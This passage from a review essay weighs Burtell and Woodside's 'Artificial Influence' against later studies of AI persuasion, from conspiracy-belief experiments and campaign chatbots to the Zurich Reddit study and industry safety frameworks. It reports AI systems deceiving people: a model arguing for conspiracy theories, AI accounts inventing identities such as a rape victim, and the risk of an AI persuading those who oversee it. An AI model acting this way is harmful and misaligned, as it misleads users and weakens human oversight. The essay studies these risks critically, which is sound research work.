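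A simple rule against falsehoods helped most where the belief was false, which is encouraging for the truthful AI that Burtell and Woodside hoped for. But the rule did not remove the effect, and a person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out. Stronger safeguards are possible, since GPT-5.2 refused almost every time, but they don't help once someone has a model without them.

Accurate beliefs had an advantage in other respects. When the AI with no safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing against theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguing for them had little effect.

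Burtell and Woodside wrote mostly about the potential harms of AI persuasion and gave much less attention to AI's potential to correct long-held false beliefs. These experiments support their concern about deception but show that their account was incomplete. The experiments also support the suggestion that AI could help people defend themselves against other AI systems. After the version without safeguards had argued for a theory, a corrective conversation lowered belief in it by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, those participants received the correction immediately, and the researchers told them that the AI had misled them. People who encounter a persuasive chatbot outside an experiment may not be corrected or told that they were misled.

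### Whether distrust protects people

The evidence supports Burtell and Woodside's suggestion that distrust can make AI less persuasive, but distrust seems to be a fairly weak defence.

When Costello, Pennycook and Rand planned their study, most earlier research had found that people were less receptive to advice and corrections labelled as coming from AI. They told participants about the AI and still found a large effect. People with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, which is consistent with the distrust argument. But even in groups with minimal trust in AI, the estimated fall in belief was typically about 10 points.

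Other studies have examined whether it matters if people think they are talking to a machine or a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people took it for a human. Dolan (2025) explains in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeeded "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that being seen as a machine is a disadvantage that good arguments can overcome.

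Being recognised as an AI may sometimes make a persuader more effective. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues organised, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four. Those who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position than those who believed it was human. This is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede a point when no human is there to see them lose, or they may have guessed that an opponent was an AI because its arguments were good. Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against AI fits the first explanation.

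This evidence supports Burtell and Woodside's doubts about labels. A label identifies the speaker as an AI but gives people no reason to think its arguments are bad. A warning about the system's motives may reduce persuasion more. DiGiuseppe found that warning people of an AI's partisan bias reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, though most of the effect remained.

People's trust is also a poor guide to whether an AI is being honest with them. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated the AI that argued for conspiracy theories as more collaborative and more informative than the one that argued against them. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among participants who spoke with the AI arguing for the theories, compared with 0.37 points among those who spoke with the other. The difference is small and may have arisen because participants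 had picked theories they already found partly credible, so the misleading AI seemed to agree with them. Still, if people could sense that they were being misled, the misleading AI should have gained less trust than the other.

### Companion relationships

Burtell and Woodside's most worrying examples of personal persuasion involved AI companions, for which users would feel an affection they don't feel for advertisers. They imagined a virtual romantic partner that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant paid for the mention, or that asks what its user thought of an election debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates.

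They had some evidence that people form these attachments. In a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, users soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives, and one called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing". This shows that users trusted the chatbot, but not that trust made them easier to persuade.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that comes a little closer. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical. But a friendly style is only one part of a relationship, and people may react differently to a chatbot they have just started using than to one they have confided in regularly for a year.

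A direct test would give people a companion chatbot for several months, then randomly assign them to hear the same argument from either that companion or an unfamiliar chatbot. If the companion changed more minds, the difference would measure the effect of the relationship. The evidence so far is too limited to say whether that effect would be much larger than the half point gained from knowing someone's age and politics, or just as small.

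## Mass influence and the debate over persuasion as a dangerous capability

Burtell and Woodside worried most about how AI persuasion could affect society as a whole, not only the people it persuades. Their argument has five steps.

1. AI systems become very persuasive, for instance more so than 99% of humans.
2. These systems spread without regulation.
3. Public discourse deteriorates. Truth has less influence on what people believe, and trust between humans and machines may fall.
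4. Most persuasive power sits in machines, so people's beliefs come to follow the machines or the few people who run them.
5. Humans lose some control over their own future.

Burtell and Woodside offered the 99% figure as an example and did not explain why problems would start there rather than at 90% or 99.9%. Any step of the argument can fail, so evidence for the first step does not establish the later ones.

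### More persuasive than 99% of humans

In text conversations between strangers, AI is probably more persuasive than 99% of people. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, covering 275 people (43 debaters were assessed both before and after coaching). None exceeded the AI average. They also used the spread of ability within each group to estimate the chance that a new member would beat the AI, which was below 0.1% for every group, including the debaters.

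The estimate of each person's persuasiveness is imprecise, because a typical debater had about 18 conversations and a typical layperson about eight. The statistical model allowed for this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, which also makes an exceptionally persuasive person harder to spot. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three estimates were then significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

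Whether AI has passed the mark for persuasion in general depends on what counts as persuasion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. By that standard, Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. That estimate is compatible with the experimental results, since a politician who would lose to a chatbot in a text debate may still be far better at winning a party's nomination.

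The second step, spread without regulation, has partly happened. Burtell and Woodside noted in 2023 that anyone could rent the hardware to run a model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour. By 2025, a Llama model that fits on a good laptop could argue about as persuasively as GPT-4o. Some regulation exists, but it is narrow. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. This requirement does not limit how persuasive the assistant can be.

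### Getting people to listen

AI must get many people's attention before it can change a society's beliefs. The experiments avoided this problem by paying participants to have a conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part and attention the hard part. Tadepalli makes the same objection in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) and adds that people willing to join such a study may not hold their views very strongly.

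Political campaigns in 2026 provided some evidence of how often people engage with chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a chatbot that would answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

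Reply rates in the midterm campaigns were also low. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting company Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. But he also said that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the company texted the same people several times. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied.

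Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts, and that a few talk to the chatbot for hours. If a campaign texted a million people and 1% replied, that would make 1,000 to 2,000 long conversations. If these raised support by about 20 percentage points, the larger of the two effects that Chen and colleagues measured, the campaign would gain 200 to 400 supporters. That might decide a close local race, but it would not change a country's opinions. Even this estimate may be too high, since people who answer a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate.

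Most of the effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but one conversation left little lasting change. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

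Writing arguments has become almost free, but the cost of getting people to read them also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods, including the expense of reaching voters.

Campaigns have tried the technology despite these costs. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used chatbots to text voters even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI."

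### Advertisements and fake accounts

Campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The total later reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements.

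Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), won his Senate race in Texas. But an AI-generated video is a one-way advertisement, so its failure is weak evidence about the conversational systems that did so well in experiments.

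Covert influence operations, in which a government or company hides its role in spreading a message, have also had little visible success. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, described five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be better hidden. The 2024 operations also used much weaker models than those now available.

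Fake accounts may influence people without winning any arguments. Burtell and Woodside worried about "astroturfing", where someone posts under many names to make an opinion look popular. People who misjudge what others think may conform to an opinion that few hold. AI makes such impersonation much cheaper, and nobody has to sit through a long conversation to be influenced by it. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed any minds. That may be right, but it is an impression, and measuring the effect would require comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not.

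### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid study comes from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a comment changes someone's view, they can give its author a "delta", and the researchers used these awards to measure success. The researchers should not have run the experiment as they did, and they abandoned plans to publish after a public backlash.

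According to Linch, the AI accounts changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of users. One account falsely claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that this deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will not follow research ethics either.

Linch also compares the result with OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments from the same forum. Linch takes the gap as a sign that controlled tests underestimate what AI can do. But OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Reddit users reported whether a comment had changed their own minds. Invented personal experience could sway the person a comment addresses much more than it would raise a contractor's rating.

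The experiment shows that AI can persuade people who do not know they are in a study, but not that it can get people to pay attention in the first place. People post on r/ChangeMyView to read opposing arguments, unlike a voter who receives an unexpected text. The awards also cannot show whether a change of mind lasted.

### Why election results settle little

Tadepalli argues that if AI campaigning had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they bought most of the AI advertisements. Polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is evidence against AI advertising having given Republicans a large late advantage, but it cannot rule out smaller effects.

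An election has no control group, so the result cannot show whether the advertisements reduced the Republicans' margin of defeat or increased it by annoying people. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. Tadepalli's test would also miss people whom AI persuaded months before election day, because the final polls would already include their changed views.

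A victory is equally weak evidence that AI works. Taylor won in Wisconsin after Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to help her, but the race was lopsided and only about 10,000 people had replied to the chatbot. A campaign could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which voters receive an AI text and later asking both groups how they voted. The comparison should include people who ignored the text, since leaving them out would hide the difficulty of getting voters' attention.

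### Influence through everyday assistants

The argument that people will not listen is much weaker when they start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Users of the social network X also call on its chatbot, Grok, during public political arguments. This kind of influence would not show up in a campaign's reply rates or advertising budget. Tadepalli deliberately covers only political and social-media persuasion, so the failures described there do not rule out such influence.

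Everyday assistants also fit Burtell and Woodside's fourth step better than campaign chatbots do. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots may largely cancel out each other's influence. But if both sides and the voters rely on models from the same few companies, those companies could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could then gain power even if everyone had equal access to it.

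Such influence can be unintentional. When Frantzi and colleagues did not assign GPT-4o a position on feminism, the opinions of people who talked to it still moved in one direction. A small shift of that kind across a whole population would be hard to detect because almost everyone uses similar assistants, leaving few people for a comparison group.

This makes the fourth step plausible but does not show that it has happened. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal is not necessarily facing a determined persuader, and can consult another assistant or a newspaper. If the two assistants disagree, their influence may partly cancel out. Researchers could test Burtell and Woodside's concern by randomly assigning people to use different assistants for several months and tracking their opinions. If people's opinions moved towards the answers of the assistant they used, that would be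 direct evidence for the concern.

AI could also spread persuasive power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled advocacy might help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. They add that AI should be compared with the persuasion it replaces, much of which is selective or misleading. A chatbot might leave a voter better informed than the attack advertisement they would otherwise have seen. Burtell and Woodside's third step, the decline of public discourse, therefore depends partly on how good it would have been without AI.

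Even if many people came to share an AI's opinions, humans would not necessarily lose control. People could still notice the influence, change the system or vote for new rules. The danger would be greatest if the AI also persuaded people that no change was needed, or persuaded those responsible for checking it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this last risk, which would not require mass influence because the AI would need to convince only a few people in important positions.

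### How researchers cite the paper

Researchers have mostly cited "Artificial Influence" to explain why persuasion matters. Salvi and colleagues cite it in their study of debates with GPT-4, as do Hackenburg and colleagues in their 2025 *Science* paper. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, also cites it, as does *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen's review of persuasion and deception by language models. All four cite it as a statement of concern or a call for safeguards rather than as evidence that AI is persuasive, which is appropriate because "Artificial Influence" contains no experiments.

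The paper is also of limited use for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Such a test needs a task, a human baseline and a level at which the developer must act. Burtell and Woodside suggested a possible level, being more persuasive than 99% of humans, but no task or baseline, so later researchers had to supply those.

### Persuasion in official frameworks

Companies and governments have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs with capabilities such as hacking and weapons design. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy for managing severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model would reach the highest level of persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the policy, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" after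 safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI made this decision before the strongest evidence appeared, which was the *Science* study and the defeat of the expert debaters. The change did not mean that OpenAI considered persuasion harmless, but it removed a threshold that could stop a release and relied more on controlling how people use a model after its release.

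In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This is much narrower than Burtell and Woodside's definition of persuasion, which includes any change of belief. Winning more debates than a champion would not by itself put an AI at this level, because the level also depends on how much harm the ability could cause.

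The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers who sign its safety chapter must assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it, and so agreed to assess a risk closely related to persuasion, which it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

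The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by an international group of experts and backed by many governments, took a middle position. It concluded that in experiments AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. The debater experiments have since strengthened the first conclusion, and the 2026 campaign figures give little reason to revise the second.

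The two companies' frameworks and the EU code do not cite "Artificial Influence". Their writers may still have read it, since such documents mostly set out definitions and thresholds and do not review research. The closest connection is through El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, who discussed Burtell and Woodside's definition in their work on the mechanisms of manipulation. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which later drew on its research into those mechanisms when it added manipulation to its framework. This shows that the paper was part of the same discussion, but not that it influenced DeepMind's decision.
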